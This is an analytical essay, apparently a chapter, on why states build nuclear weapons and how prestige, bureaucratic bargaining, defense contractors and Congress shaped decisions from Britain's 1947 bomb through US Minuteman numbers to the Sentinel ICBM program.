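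In Perrin's account, the ministers were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant because of its cost. Bevin arrived late and said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to the way the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had just talked to him. So the flag stood for bargaining power in Washington as well as pride. The ministers were also deciding whether to build a plant, not the bomb itself.

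On 8 January 1947, six British ministers formally decided to build the bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history of the decision, describes the prime minister, Clement Attlee, rather than Bevin, as the driving force. In August 1946 the US Congress had banned the sharing of nuclear information even with allies, although British scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Relations with Moscow were getting worse, and NATO was more than two years away. The ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting, and the country could not afford the project. The history concludes that ministers wanted independence and protection, and that prestige was only part of their motive. Britain also had no American guarantee then, so security explains its early bomb better than it first seemed to.

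Michael Quinlan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence from 1988 to 1992, read the cabinet papers in a similar way. He found a concern for prestige, in the sense that other countries would keep taking Britain seriously, along with hopes of influence in Washington. He found hardly any of the Gaullist idea that a great historic nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. Quinlan had worked on the policy himself and may have preferred to remember it as sober.

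Prestige is easier to see in the 1954 decision by Winston Churchill's cabinet to build a hydrogen bomb. Britain already had atomic weapons and an alliance. Two years later, the French sociologist Raymond Aron guessed that the British were after a "certificate of grandeur", and the British Academy volume finds a similar tone in the military chiefs' briefing to the cabinet. But the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so the chiefs also had a security reason to want the bomb.

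### Proud leaders and India's 1998 tests

Even if rank mattered in London and Paris, it remains unclear why some leaders want a bomb and others whose countries have a similar claim to greatness do not. In a 2006 book on the psychology of proliferation, Jacques Hymans looked for the answer in the leaders themselves, comparing France and India, which built the bomb, with Australia and Argentina, which did not. He classified leaders by whether they thought their nation's interests were opposed to those of a particular foreign country, and whether they thought their nation was at least that country's equal.

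Hymans used the term "oppositional nationalists" for leaders who see a rival as hostile and consider their own nation its equal or superior. Their hostility produces fear, which makes the danger seem larger and more urgent. Their pride makes them confident that their country can build the weapon and that it should not rely on anyone else. Together, he argued, fear and pride make these leaders want the bomb without the usual weighing of its disadvantages. A leader who is afraid but not proud is more likely to look for a protector.

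This motive differs from O'Neill's prestige, because such a leader would want the bomb even if no foreign government were impressed. It would also explain why so few of the states that could build a bomb have done so, since such leaders are rare. Hymans coded leaders' speeches to avoid inferring their personalities from their decisions.

India's tests of May 1998 fit his theory well. P. V. Narasimha Rao, a Congress prime minister, had prepared a test in late 1995 but called it off after the United States detected the preparations and objected. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), ordered tests during his 13-day government in 1996 but dropped the plan because he lacked a majority. He returned to office in March 1998, and India tested within two months. The threats from China and Pakistan had changed much less over this period than India's leadership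 had.

Vajpayee, like de Gaulle, gave both security and prestige as reasons for having nuclear weapons. In a letter to President Clinton, he cited China, a nuclear power on India's border that had helped Pakistan. He told the Indian parliament that nuclear status was India's due, "the right of one-sixth of humankind".

But Rao is hard to explain with this theory, because he came close to testing without being an obvious example of the type. By 1998 India also faced a new Pakistani medium-range missile, tested that April, and growing pressure to sign the 1996 test ban treaty. It is also hard to separate Vajpayee's psychology from his party's policy. The BJP's predecessor had been demanding a bomb since the 1960s, and the BJP had promised one in its election manifesto, so a different BJP leader might also have tested.

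In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, O'Neill rejects the military case for India's bomb, arguing that India faced no realistic threat to its existence and became less safe once Pakistan had built one too. The second claim goes too far, since Pakistan's program began before India's first explosion. But Pakistan did respond to India's 1998 tests with its own later that month.

### Ukraine: prestige from giving up the bomb

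When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left more than 4,000 nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In November 1994 the Ukrainian parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons left the country in June 1996. Realists such as John Mearsheimer had warned that Ukraine needed the weapons against Russia. Public support for keeping an arsenal had also risen, from 18 percent in May 1992 to 36 percent in March 1993 and as much as 45 percent that summer.

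Sagan thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the difference. In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament voted 355 to 4 to declare that it would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Many of the deputies were communists who later took a pro-nuclear position. They wanted to separate Ukraine from Moscow, and renouncing nuclear weapons was a way of acting like a sovereign state. Anyone who later wanted to keep the arsenal had to argue for breaking a promise. Keeping it would also have made Ukraine an outcast alongside North Korea and Iraq, whereas France and China had entered the nuclear club as recognised powers.

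A simpler explanation is that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons because of money and pressure. The United States paid to transport and dismantle them, and it and its allies made clear that Ukraine's economy would suffer if it kept them. Sagan accepts that this pressure was critical, but argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the threats more credible and the payments easier to accept, because without it the American money would have looked like a crude purchase of Ukrainian weapons.

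Another explanation is that Ukraine had less to give up than the size of its arsenal suggests. Moscow kept the codes for the strategic missiles, so Ukraine could not launch them. Its missile industry might eventually have found a way around the codes, but at great expense and with Russia watching. This makes Ukraine a weaker test of the norms model, because giving up a working deterrent would have been much harder than giving up an expensive project to obtain one.

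In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Many people in Ukraine and elsewhere now think giving up the weapons was a mistake, and Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about his part in it. Defenders of the decision reply that Ukraine could not have used the weapons and would have faced isolation, or perhaps a Russian attack, if it had tried to take control of them.

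Russia's invasion is better evidence of whether Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons was wise than of why its leaders made it. But the invasion shows that the threat realists described was real. If Ukraine gave up its weapons despite this threat, the security model has more difficulty explaining the decision than it seemed to in the 1990s, except to the extent that Ukraine's lack of launch codes explains it.

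### What a test explosion was for

If prestige depends on a public threshold, a government that wants prestige has to cross it openly, while one that wants only to deter its neighbours may not need to. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons or openly tested one, but few people doubt that it has them.

American officials used this reasoning to argue for a complete test ban. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010), a collection of declassified papers, includes a 1978 memorandum by officials of the State Department and the arms control agency. They argued that a state would have to test to "win the full prestige of possessing nuclear weapons", so a ban would make the bomb less attractive. General Bernard Rogers, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that countries decide according to their vital interests and that he saw no causal link between a test ban and proliferation.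 Each side's theory of proliferation matched its opinion of the treaty, which is a reason for caution about both theories.

Tests also had a practical use. McNamara advised Kennedy in 1962 that a country could not be sure of its weapons without testing them, unless another nuclear power supplied the detailed design. India's scientists used the 1998 tests to try new designs, including one they described as thermonuclear. A test ban would therefore have left a new nuclear state less sure of its weapons and less visible as a nuclear power. Officials expected other countries to call a partial ban discriminatory because the established powers already had test data and status.

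Concern for legitimacy could also influence the strongest of those powers. Until January 1995, the United States insisted that the test ban treaty must let members withdraw after ten years, and Pentagon officials argued that American security required this. Sagan reports that the Clinton administration gave up the demand because non-nuclear states considered it illegitimate and the administration feared losing their support for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

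## How did rivalry inside governments shape the number and type of weapons?

Realists concede that once a country has the bomb, competition between agencies for money may determine how many missiles it builds. The theory of bureaucratic politics holds that government decisions result from bargaining among agencies with different interests and information. Its best-known statement is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, applied the same ideas to missile defence.

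### Routines and bargains

One of the two mechanisms Allison described is routine. A large organisation cannot treat every problem as new, so it divides up the work and follows standard procedures, and its leaders mostly hear about options it has already prepared. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, retells an example from the Cuban missile crisis. When Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missile sites, the Air Force talked of some 500 sorties against about 40 known sites, because its existing plan was for an air attack to accompany an invasion.

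Routine planning can enlarge an arsenal in a similar way. Pentagon planners started from a list of targets, allowed for weapons that would fail or that a Soviet attack would destroy, and worked out how many they needed. The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the list for 1967 at 1,350 to 2,200 aim points, only 200 of which were cities and industrial areas. Most of the uncertainty was about the number of Soviet missile sites, so a higher estimate of Soviet missiles could raise the requirement without anyone deciding that the country needed a different kind of force.

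The other mechanism is bargaining. Officials want different things partly because of the posts they hold, and each agency defends its budget, independence, morale and range of duties. The result is a compromise that may be nobody's first choice. For example, a table in McNamara's memorandum shows what each service chief wanted to order in the 1963 budget. Minuteman was the Air Force's new land-based missile, and Polaris was the Navy's submarine missile.

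| Missiles to order | Army | Navy | Air Force | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs together | McNamara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman, in silos | at most 100 | at most 100 | 600 | at most 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Polaris | 96 | 160 | 0 | 96 | 128 | 96 |

The agreed figure of 128 Polaris missiles was exactly halfway between the Navy's request and the Army's, and none of the chiefs had asked for it. The agreement left part of the dispute open. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay wanted extra money for parts with long delivery times, so that the Air Force and Navy could still reach their own higher goals later.

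### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and Sputnik followed that autumn. American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. The CIA's own history (CIA, 1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to that estimate and attributes the long dispute to a shortage of information.

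US agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, written by CIA staff in May 1961, lists their forecasts from a year earlier. The Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961 and 200 in mid-1963. The CIA expected 150 and 400, and the Air Force expected 200 and 700.

The Air Force's estimate was higher than the Army and Navy's, as the bargaining theory predicts, since the Air Force would have built most of the American reply and the other two services would have competed with it for the money. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its figure for 1961 was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. In September 1961 a new national estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even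 the Army and Navy, which had a motive to play down the threat, had overestimated it at least twofold. Organisational interest may explain why the agencies' estimates differed, but it can't explain why they were all too high.

Better intelligence ended the dispute in late 1961. The CIA history credits secret agents, intercepted communications and photographs, which by then came from the Corona satellites.

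Spending had started to rise before that. In early February 1961 a newspaper reported, apparently after a briefing by McNamara, that the gap was unlikely to appear, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Later that month he nevertheless proposed about $2 billion in extra defence spending, of which State Department records list $1,088 million under strategic forces and air defence. He wanted to bring forward five Polaris submarines by ten months and double the capacity for building Minutemen. *Missile Hearings* (1961) records that in March Kennedy added 150 Minutemen in silos, partly in exchange for dropping two squadrons of the larger Titan and deferring a mobile version of Minuteman.

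These early orders are easy to defend, because officials received firm figures only in June and September. The decision to keep building after September is harder to justify, because McNamara's memorandum that month already included an estimate of only 25 to 50 Soviet launchers, and he described the Soviet build-up as deliberately paced. He argued that the future was uncertain, since the Soviets might have 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964, or about 850 if the Air Force was right. But he also wrote that the United States would soon be able to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, with about 26 months between an order and a missile in its silo. That spare capacity already provided some insurance, which weakens the case for buying so many missiles in advance.

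### One thousand Minutemen

The Air Force's ambitions for Minuteman grew quickly. In February 1958, six months after the Soviet ICBM test, the Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) called for 400 missiles by mid-1964 and described its missile total as a "firm requirement". The outgoing Eisenhower administration planned 540 by the same date. By September 1961 the Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on railway cars by mid-1967. The later date explains some of the increase, but the US estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen sharply in the meantime.

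McNamara proposed 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 on railway cars. Together, the Air Force and Navy proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his over five years, and he argued that the extra weapons would add very little. His calculations for 1967 supported this for attacks on Soviet cities, where both forces destroyed the same share of urban industry under optimistic, middling and pessimistic assumptions. Against Soviet missiles, the larger force did better. It destroyed 25 percent of the hardened sites on middling assumptions, compared with 7 percent for his own force, and 97 percent of the unprotected sites on pessimistic ones, compared with 43 percent. The Air Force, whose officers thought their job was to destroy the enemy's forces, therefore had a military reason for wanting more. McNamara also wanted to be able to strike Soviet forces at the time, but he valued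 that ability less.

White House staff pressed Defence Secretary Robert McNamara to buy fewer missiles. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) summarised the views of the advisers who had reviewed McNamara's budget. All of them agreed that he needed no more missiles than he had proposed, and most thought he was buying more than he could justify "on purely military grounds". They asked, for example, why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order would threaten about 150. They also warned that the public had come to expect ever more missiles and that persuading people to accept a lower figure would take a major effort. The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, tried and failed to get cuts.

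The clearest sign of bargaining is that the reasons for the missile force kept changing while its size hardly did. Kaysen pointed this out to his superior, McGeorge Bundy, in a 1963 note that the State Department later published. McNamara justified the missiles in 1961 as a way to destroy Soviet forces, in 1962 as a way to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 as a guarantee of "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society even after a Soviet first strike. The planned total of land- and sea-based missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 and then to 1,972, while the estimated number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750.

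Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest number the services would accept. By then the plan was for 1,200 Minutemen by 1969, and Kaysen thought the same arguments would support 950. McNamara's case for the larger number relied on a pessimistic scenario in which six things went wrong. Kaysen calculated that if each had an even chance, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. The true chance was probably higher, though still small, because the six probably weren't independent. A Soviet government that built fallout shelters, for example, might well have built missile defences too.

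Two months later the budget director, Gordon (1963), made a similar case to the new president in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. He used McNamara's definition of assured destruction, which was killing 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. He showed that under expected conditions the bombers, submarines and older missiles could do this without any Minutemen. Under pessimistic conditions they could not, but a force with 950 Minutemen could kill 29 percent of the population and destroy half of industry. Raising the number to 1,200 added three percentage points to each figure. Gordon wanted only to slow the program, which would save $571 million in the 1965 budget.

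Gordon also listed the obstacles. Estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, and Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no new build-up. The other chiefs had already agreed to McNamara's figure, which was well below what the Air Force wanted, and a new cut would have reopened that agreement. Kaysen had let the matter drop partly because of the "undesirability of presenting a target to Goldwaterism". Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted a stronger military, became the Republican presidential candidate the next year.

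The final number was lower than 1,200. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon memorandum of November 1965, kept the missile force at the "previously approved level of 1,000". Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* treated the Kennedy build-up as a political compromise as well as a strategic choice, and the declassified papers support him. The compromise was unequal, however, because the Air Force got fewer than half the missiles it had asked for.

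### The missile defence that nobody wanted

Halperin used McNamara's September 1967 speech on action and reaction to show what goes wrong when people explain a decision as if the government had one mind. In Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), a chapter of his book on bureaucratic politics, he set out four puzzles:

- In January 1967 President Johnson asked Congress for money to deploy a defence but put off the decision to start.
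- McNamara announced the deployment at the end of a speech about why a defence against the Soviet Union could not work.
- McNamara said that the system was for use against China, while the Joint Chiefs and leading senators called it the start of a defence against the Soviet Union.
- The first construction looked the same as it would have if the aim were to protect cities from a large Soviet attack.

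Bargaining explains all of this more easily than a single national interest does. The Joint Chiefs and their allies in Congress wanted a large system, and McNamara wanted none aimed at the Soviets. Johnson had an election coming. Carl Kaysen and the scientist George Rathjens, writing decades later, thought that Johnson feared the Republicans would attack him for failing to build a defence, and they saw the same motive in President Bush's later deployment. A small system gave the chiefs a first step, McNamara a limit, and Johnson an answer to the Republicans. Advocates of a larger system were open about wanting a defence against the Soviets. "The main threat is from Russia, not China," an Army general told Time in *Defense the Missing Card*.

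Routine may explain the construction. Army engineers had worked for years on systems to defend American cities against Soviet missiles, and they apparently began building the kind they knew.

The Chinese threat was real enough, since China had tested a bomb in 1964 and a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles in 1966. But the argument for a small defence predated the Chinese bomb. In 1961 McNamara had wanted to defend six cities with an earlier system, Nike Zeus, partly to prevent blackmail by "secondary powers". Kennedy's advisers objected that a six-city defence could not stay small, because other cities would demand protection too. They expected the cost to rise from $3.6 billion to about $15 billion. In 1967 McNamara gave much the same warning about the system he was announcing.

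A later study, *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, compared four explanations of the decision to deploy the ABM system, including national interest and bureaucratic politics, and concluded that each president's domestic political needs explained it best. In March 1969 Richard Nixon changed the system's purpose to protecting American missiles from a Soviet first strike, which the study attributes to the different political situation he faced. If the study is right, Johnson's fear of the Republicans mattered more than the quarrel between McNamara and the chiefs. Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM: Bureaucratic and Domestic Politics in the Johnson Administration* (1972) allowed for both influences.

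### Multiple warheads, where everyone agreed

Bargaining between agencies is hard to see when they all support the same weapon. In the 1960s the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could strike a different target. *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood's history of the decision, describes supporters who wanted the weapon for different reasons. The Air Force wanted to strike more targets, and the Navy wanted to get past Soviet missile defences. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could refuse requests for more missiles because each one could now hit more targets.

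The security explanation also works here, because the Soviet Union was developing missile defences and later built them around Moscow. McNamara's 1961 memorandum already mentioned multiple warheads, along with decoys, as a way to get through such defences. But because multiple warheads satisfied so many agencies, they had few opponents inside the government to ask what would happen when the Soviet Union copied them. The Soviets put them on larger missiles in the 1970s, and Pentagon officials then worried that the Minuteman missiles had become vulnerable.

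### What the five tests find

| Test | Orders after the missile gap | Minuteman numbers | Missile defence, 1967 | Multiple warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the push come before the threat? | No, the Soviet missile test came first | No, but the request grew as the estimated threat shrank | Partly, since the case for a small defence predated China's bomb | Partly, since Soviet defences were still in development |
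| Whom did leaders consult? | Services, intelligence agencies, White House staff | Services, Budget Bureau, White House staff | Joint Chiefs and senators, among others | Many agencies, nearly all in favour |
| Did the weapon fit the threat? | Only if the Soviets built far more missiles | Yes in type, doubtful in number | Poorly, if China was the target | Yes, if Soviet defences spread |
| Did equally threatened states choose alike? | No, the Soviets faced more missiles and built few | No, for the same reason | Roughly, since Moscow also got a defence | Yes, but the Soviets followed later |
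| Did positions follow stakes while the threat stayed the same? | Partly, but the CIA sided with the Air Force for 1961 | Yes, each service preferred its own missile | No for McNamara, who changed his mind in the same job | No dispute to compare |

Whether a president consulted the military is a poor test of whether security or domestic interests drove his weapons decisions. Kennedy and Johnson consulted the military, as a government worried about defence would, but the military also had the most to gain. Comparing states is also weak evidence, because only the Soviet Union was in a similar position, and its industry had interests of its own.

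The most useful comparison is between services that stood to gain different things. The 1961 budget requests come close to isolating the effect of those interests, because all the services faced the same Soviet Union at the same time. The Air Force wanted six times as many Minutemen as the Army or Navy would accept, and no Polaris submarine missiles. Some of the difference may have come from expertise rather than self-interest, since Air Force officers knew missiles in silos best. But expertise alone would be unlikely to lead them to request no submarine missiles, when submarines were the hardest weapons for the Soviets to find.

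### Do presidents run the bargaining?

Krasner mainly objects that the theory of bureaucratic politics underrates the president's power. Presidents appoint the heads of the departments, decide whose advice they hear, and influence every agency's budget. He thinks agencies make policy on their own only where the president isn't paying attention. He also thinks the theory is dangerous, because it lets elected leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own choices.

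Officials do not reliably take the view that goes with their job. In the Cuban missile crisis the secretary of defense was among the more cautious advisers, and over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense favoured diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Allison allowed for this by adding that officials bring their own "baggage" of beliefs to a post, but his theory can then explain both officials who follow their agency's interest and those who don't.

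The political scientist Robert Art made a related complaint in 1973. He thought the theory was too vague to be worth using and neglected domestic politics and the beliefs shared by a generation of leaders. Shared beliefs do seem to matter in the Minuteman case. McNamara wrote that the United States had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered" in intercontinental missiles. Nobody in these disputes proposed otherwise, and they argued about how large the margin should be.

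Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of the theory. They credited Allison with making political scientists state their explanations openly, but found his own assumptions hard to identify. In his model of routine, agencies sometimes have conflicting goals, and in his model of bargaining, officials are sometimes muddled and have limited attention, so the two models overlap. They found the bargaining model too complicated to produce many testable predictions, and thought that Allison and Halperin had made matters worse in 1972 by merging the two models.

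Defenders of the theory can answer Krasner with a weaker claim, that a president can overrule an agency but has to decide how often to do so and what to give up in return. He chooses his secretary of defense but inherits the Air Force, with its officers, plans and allies in Congress. Kennedy and McNamara refused 1,600 of the 2,600 Minuteman missiles the Air Force wanted, but their concessions included missiles that White House staff thought unnecessary. Hoyt adds that, despite the criticism, the theory remains the most fully developed account of how officials make foreign policy together.

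The charge that no evidence could refute the theory is harder to answer, but some of its claims are specific enough to be wrong. If the Air Force had asked for more submarines and fewer Minutemen, that would have counted against the theory. Kaysen made two such claims in 1963. He guessed that 1,200 Minutemen might be the fewest the services would accept, and he expected the Pentagon to answer his criticisms by changing its argument for the missiles and keeping the number. Within about two years the number had fallen to 1,000. Johnson had since beaten Goldwater, which may have made a smaller force easier to defend politically. If so, the limit had come from the voters as much as from the Air Force.

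## Did defense contractors and Congress keep weapons programs going?

President Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about arms makers on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office and while the missile gap was still in dispute. Eaton (1961) reported it that night for the UPI news agency in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*. Eisenhower's claim was weaker than the one people often take from the speech, that companies were running defence policy.

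In his 1961 farewell address, President Dwight D. Eisenhower said that the combination of a very large military and a large arms industry was new to the United States. As the Eisenhower Foundation notes, he accepted that the Cold War had made both necessary. In the passage the National Archives reproduces, he asked Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". He added that the potential for misplaced power would persist. Because influence can be unsought, the risk he described did not require a plot. The *Transcript of President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address* (1961) also contains a less remembered rule for spending, that the government should weigh each proposal for "balance between cost and hoped for advantage". He gave "a huge increase in newer elements of our defense" as an example of a tempting but costly cure. He also warned that a scientific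 and technological elite could capture public policy, which applies to the laboratories better than to the companies.

Eisenhower was an unusually well-placed witness because he had been both a general and a president. But he named no company, weapon or vote, and he did not explain how the influence worked.

### The triangle and the production line

Gordon Adams described one mechanism in *The Iron Triangle* (1981), a study of eight large contractors in the 1970s. The military services, contractors and congressional committees can each supply what the others need. A service wants a weapon and needs Congress to fund it. A contractor wants the order, and its engineers help the service decide what to ask for. Committee members want work for their districts, and they depend on the service and the contractor for much of their information. People also move between the three groups, and Adams counted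 nearly 2,000 who changed jobs between the government and the eight companies during the decade.

The members of Adams's triangle mostly want the same weapon, as the agencies did with multiple warheads, so perhaps none of them has a reason to ask whether the country needs it.

James Kurth proposed a more specific mechanism in *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973). He looked at the main aerospace production lines and found that when one was finishing a large order, the government usually gave it a new weapons order, or follow-on contract, at about the same time. The new weapon often resembled the old one. Kurth called this pattern the follow-on imperative. Four of the successions that fit his argument are below, with dates for the weapons.

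| Producer | Outgoing weapon | Next weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Dynamics, Texas | B-58 bomber, last delivered October 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, contract November 1962 |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport aircraft, last delivered early 1968 | C-5 transport aircraft, contract 1965, first flight June 1968 |
| Lockheed, California | Polaris submarine missile, deployed 1960 | Poseidon, deployed 1971, then Trident, 1979 |
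| Boeing | Minuteman I, deployed 1962 | Minuteman II in the mid-1960s, then Minuteman III, 1970 |

The F-111 looks like the strongest case. Military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but McNamara overruled them and chose General Dynamics, whose plant in Texas, Vice-President Lyndon Johnson's home state, had just run out of bombers to build. McNamara said the Air Force and Navy versions of the General Dynamics aircraft shared more parts than Boeing's, which would save money. A Senate committee investigated the decision but did not settle the matter.

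The pattern has other possible explanations. Weapons in the same class tend to age together, so a successor may be due anyway when the old production line is finishing. A company with an empty factory and idle engineers has good reason to bid low, as Lockheed did against Boeing for the C-5, and the government may choose it on price. Officials may also want to keep a design team together in case of war, which is a security reason for a follow-on contract. There were only a handful of large producers, and most had some production running out at any given time, so some of the matches would have happened by chance.

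Kurth's list also explains who got a contract better than why the contract existed. If Boeing had won the F-111 contract, the Air Force would still have had a new fighter-bomber. The missile successions matter more for the arms race because each follow-on was a more capable nuclear weapon. But Soviet missile defences or the wish to strike more targets can also explain each of these successions.

The theory fits cancelled programs less well. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, although Rockwell had already built test aircraft and badly wanted the production order. Reagan revived the program in 1981, so Kurth's defenders can say that Rockwell got its order in the end, but it took a change of president.

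### Do local contracts win votes?

If Adams is right about Congress, members with defence work in their districts should vote for weapons more often than other members. Political scientists have tested this by trying to predict members' recorded votes on a weapon from their party, their ideology (usually measured by their votes on other issues), and the value of local contracts. They then check how much the contracts improve the prediction after accounting for party and ideology.

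Scholars have usually concluded that defense contractors and Congress did little to keep weapons programs going. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony studied the Senate's votes on missile defence from 1968 to 1970 and found that ideology predicted them better than party or contracts did. James Lindsay came to a similar conclusion about strategic weapons in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990). Liberals voted against the weapons and conservatives for them, mostly regardless of where the weapons were built.

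Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991) found that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons had grown greatly since the 1960s, and disputed the common view that the country suffers when Congress intervenes. It drew on committee and floor behaviour and on case studies of the Trident submarine, the MX and Pershing II missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The history of the MX, a large land-based missile, supports his argument. Carter planned 200 and Reagan asked for 100, but Congress limited the number to 50. In 1981 the Mormon Church and many residents of Utah and Nevada opposed a plan to move the MX among thousands of desert shelters, even though it would have brought construction work.

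There are three reasons to be careful with the voting studies, though.

- A small effect can decide a close vote. In March 1985 the House approved 21 more MX missiles by 219 votes to 213, so four members changing sides would have reversed the result.
- Recorded votes come late. By then the committees, where a member with a local stake is more likely to sit, have already decided what the choices are.
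- Ideology and local interest may not be separate. A district that has lived on military spending for decades may tend to elect hawks, and the statistics would then credit ideology with an effect that began with the payroll.

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* also challenges the consensus. Earlier studies counted only the money a district earned by supplying the military, and left out any stake its economy may have in the wider aims of national security policy. Including that stake makes economic interests look more important, but the explanation is then further from the popular idea of a legislator protecting a local factory.

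In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer found little evidence that the Pentagon places contracts for major weapons to win votes. Formal selection procedures and competition among bidders limit an individual member of Congress's influence over who wins. Politics had more effect on timing, as awards tended to bunch before elections. Pork-barrel politics looks much more common to the public than Mayer found it to be, because members claim credit for contracts they did little to obtain and companies advertise how many states their suppliers are in.

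Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) gives the popular view its best modern support, but in a considerably changed form. She argued that political support for military spending depends on how heavily a place relies on defence money, rather than on how much it receives. Los Angeles could recover from losing a large contract, but a small town with one plant could not. During the Second World War the government spread military production into areas that had little other industry. Some never found a replacement, and their representatives kept supporting military spending after the original reason had gone. This may partly explain why earlier studies, which mostly counted dollars, found so little evidence for the popular view. But many dependent places are also rural and conservative, and it is difficult to separate the effects of these traits completely from the effect of dependence.

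### Sentinel

The Air Force wants to replace the Minuteman III missile, which has been in silos since 1970, with the new LGM-35A Sentinel. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a plan for 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing, so that 400 can be on duty at any time. The Pentagon asked for $4.6 billion for Sentinel in fiscal 2027, and the Energy Department for another $913 million for its new warhead.

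In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of each Sentinel missile had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must end a program if its unit cost rises by 25 percent or more, unless it certifies that the program meets five conditions. According to the Department of Defense, these conditions include that the program is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability. The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024, but it also withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program.

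The review put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original figure as about $77.7 billion. Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* puts the program's cost at about $202 billion after inflation, and critics often cite $315 billion, the projected cost over the missile's whole life. None of these figures is current. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), by Congress's auditors, says the actual cost remains uncertain, and in September 2026 the Air Force still had no new figures ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

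Most of the increase came from construction rather than the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to convert. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 14 October 2026) reports that it now plans to dig 450 new ones, up to 120 of them on land it does not yet own. According to a Federal Register notice quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, the original plan "could not be carried forward".

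Sentinel is not a follow-on contract in Kurth's sense, because production of the Minuteman III ended in the 1970s and no missile production line was about to run out of work. Boeing, the original Minuteman contractor, dropped out of the competition in 2019, and Northrop Grumman won the $13.3 billion development contract in September 2020 as the only bidder. But the Air Force's reasons for preferring a new missile to a refurbished one included, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that it would "maintain the industrial base". The Lexington Institute, a think tank with funding from defense companies, warned that one of the two remaining American makers of large solid rocket motors could not stay in the business without some of the work. Kurth had inferred this kind of motive from dates, whereas officials and advocates of Sentinel stated it openly as a matter of national security.

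### The missile states

The senators who defend intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) call themselves the ICBM Coalition. They come from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, where the bases are, and from Utah, where much of the work on the Sentinel missile is done. They have gotten only some of what they wanted.

In a November 2009 white paper, as the START I treaty with Russia was about to expire, the coalition asked to keep all 450 deployed missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it argued that they were the most stabilising part of the nuclear force because destroying so many separate targets would be an "insurmountable challenge" for Russia. The force later fell to 400, but the coalition had more success against deeper cuts. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of military spending, reports that a 2013 review found the country could deter its enemies with a third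 fewer deployed forces, and that the coalition made the Pentagon drop the large reduction in land-based missiles it was considering.

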